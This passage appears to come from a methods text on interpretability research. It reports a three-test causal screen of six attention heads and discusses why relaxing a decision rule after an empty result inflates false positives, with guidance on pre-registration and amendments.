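| Planned joint power | 0.51 for a head with a true effect of 0.30 on every test, if the tests are independent |
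| Positive controls | 20 heads trained to carry the behaviour: 14 passed ablation, 17 patching, 17 steering and 11 all three (55%; 95% interval 32% to 77%) |
| Matched controls | None of 60 irrelevant heads passed all three tests (95% upper limit 5%) |

The results, with 90% intervals in brackets, are:

| Head | Ablation | Patching | Steering | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.4 | 0.14 (−0.06 to 0.34) | 0.52 (0.32 to 0.72) | 0.47 (0.27 to 0.67) | 2 |
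| 11.2 | 0.31 (0.11 to 0.51) | 0.17 (−0.03 to 0.37) | 0.33 (0.13 to 0.53) | 2 |
| 12.7 | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.25) | 0.08 (−0.12 to 0.28) | 0.24 (0.04 to 0.44) | 1 |
| 14.0 | −0.03 (−0.23 to 0.17) | 0.11 (−0.09 to 0.31) | 0.02 (−0.18 to 0.22) | 0 |
| 15.3 | 0.22 (0.02 to 0.42) | 0.04 (−0.16 to 0.24) | −0.06 (−0.26 to 0.14) | 1 |
| 17.9 | 0.01 (−0.19 to 0.21) | −0.08 (−0.28 to 0.12) | 0.09 (−0.11 to 0.29) | 0 |

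- Near misses: head 9.4 failed only ablation (p = 0.12), and head 11.2 failed only patching (p = 0.08).
- Exploratory analyses, chosen after the team saw the results: ablating head 9.4 together with head 10.1 lowered the metric by 1.10 (0.90 to 1.30), although ablating head 10.1 alone lowered it by only 0.06. On 600 new prompts, head 11.2 had a patching effect of 0.19 (0.09 to 0.29).
- Conclusion: it is not established that any of the six heads has all three effects on these prompts. Heads 14.0 and 17.9 have effects smaller than 0.36 on every test. The experiment does not rule out a cause with a backup, a cause outside these six heads, or a cause smaller than a head.

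The two near misses need different follow-ups. Head 9.4's ablation effect is below 0.36 even at the top of its interval, while its other effects are large. This suggests that a backup component takes over when the head is ablated, and the exploratory group ablation supports this. Head 11.2's patching interval includes both zero and 0.36, so the test was too weak to distinguish no effect from an effect of 0.36. The extra prompts suggest a real but small effect.

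If a reader initially put the probability that at least one of the six heads is a cause at 50%, the empty result lowers it to 31%, using the positive controls' measured pass rate of 55%, or to between 19% and 41% over that rate's interval. This calculation applies to causes that resemble the positive controls. The empty result hardly changes the probability that a head with a backup is a cause.

Eftekharizadeh describes a failed control as "not established", as part of an asymmetric standard for weak signals. A failure concerns only one intervention, at one place and strength, measured in one way. The variable could still act through another subspace, a non-linear encoding or components outside the tested set. Eftekharizadeh argues that if several different tests fail, the researcher can conclude that the existing evidence does not support the causal claim, but not that the claim is false.

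### Changing the rule afterwards

When no head passes all three tests, accepting heads that passed two makes a false positive much more likely. Suppose none of the 144 heads in a model causes the behaviour, and each test has a false-positive rate of 5%. If the tests are independent, at least one head passes all three in 1.8% of searches, and at least one passes two or more in 65%. A researcher who is willing to relax the rule after an empty result is in effect using the two-of-three rule from the start, so the 65% rate applies even if the paper reports the stricter rule. Fixing a fallback claim in advance avoids this problem because the reported error rate can then account for it.

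Researchers can legitimately amend a plan before they see the results the change affects. Zhang and Yang logged 17 amendments, each before they looked at the outcome concerned, and used them to widen the study or add replications, without redefining its main outcomes. Researchers can also correct mistakes, and a correction is most convincing when it goes against them, as it did for Sadhu and colleagues. If a correction turns a failure into a pass, the report should give both verdicts.

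Results from the controls can also justify a change. If all 20 positive controls fail the steering test, that test cannot detect the effect, and the researcher has good reason to replace it. Ideally, the researcher does so before anyone looks at the candidates' results. After that, it is hard to show that those results did not influence the decision, so the report should keep the original verdict next to the new one.

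A researcher who thinks the rule was wrong can write a better one and test it on new data. After the failed screen, Shan redesigned the experiment, fixed new criteria before opening the confirmation data, and found that one of 36 candidates passed on both halves of the data. The paper still reports the failed stage as a separate result. However, Shan's record of when the criteria were fixed is private, so readers can't check that this happened before the confirmation data was opened. A public registration would have let them check.
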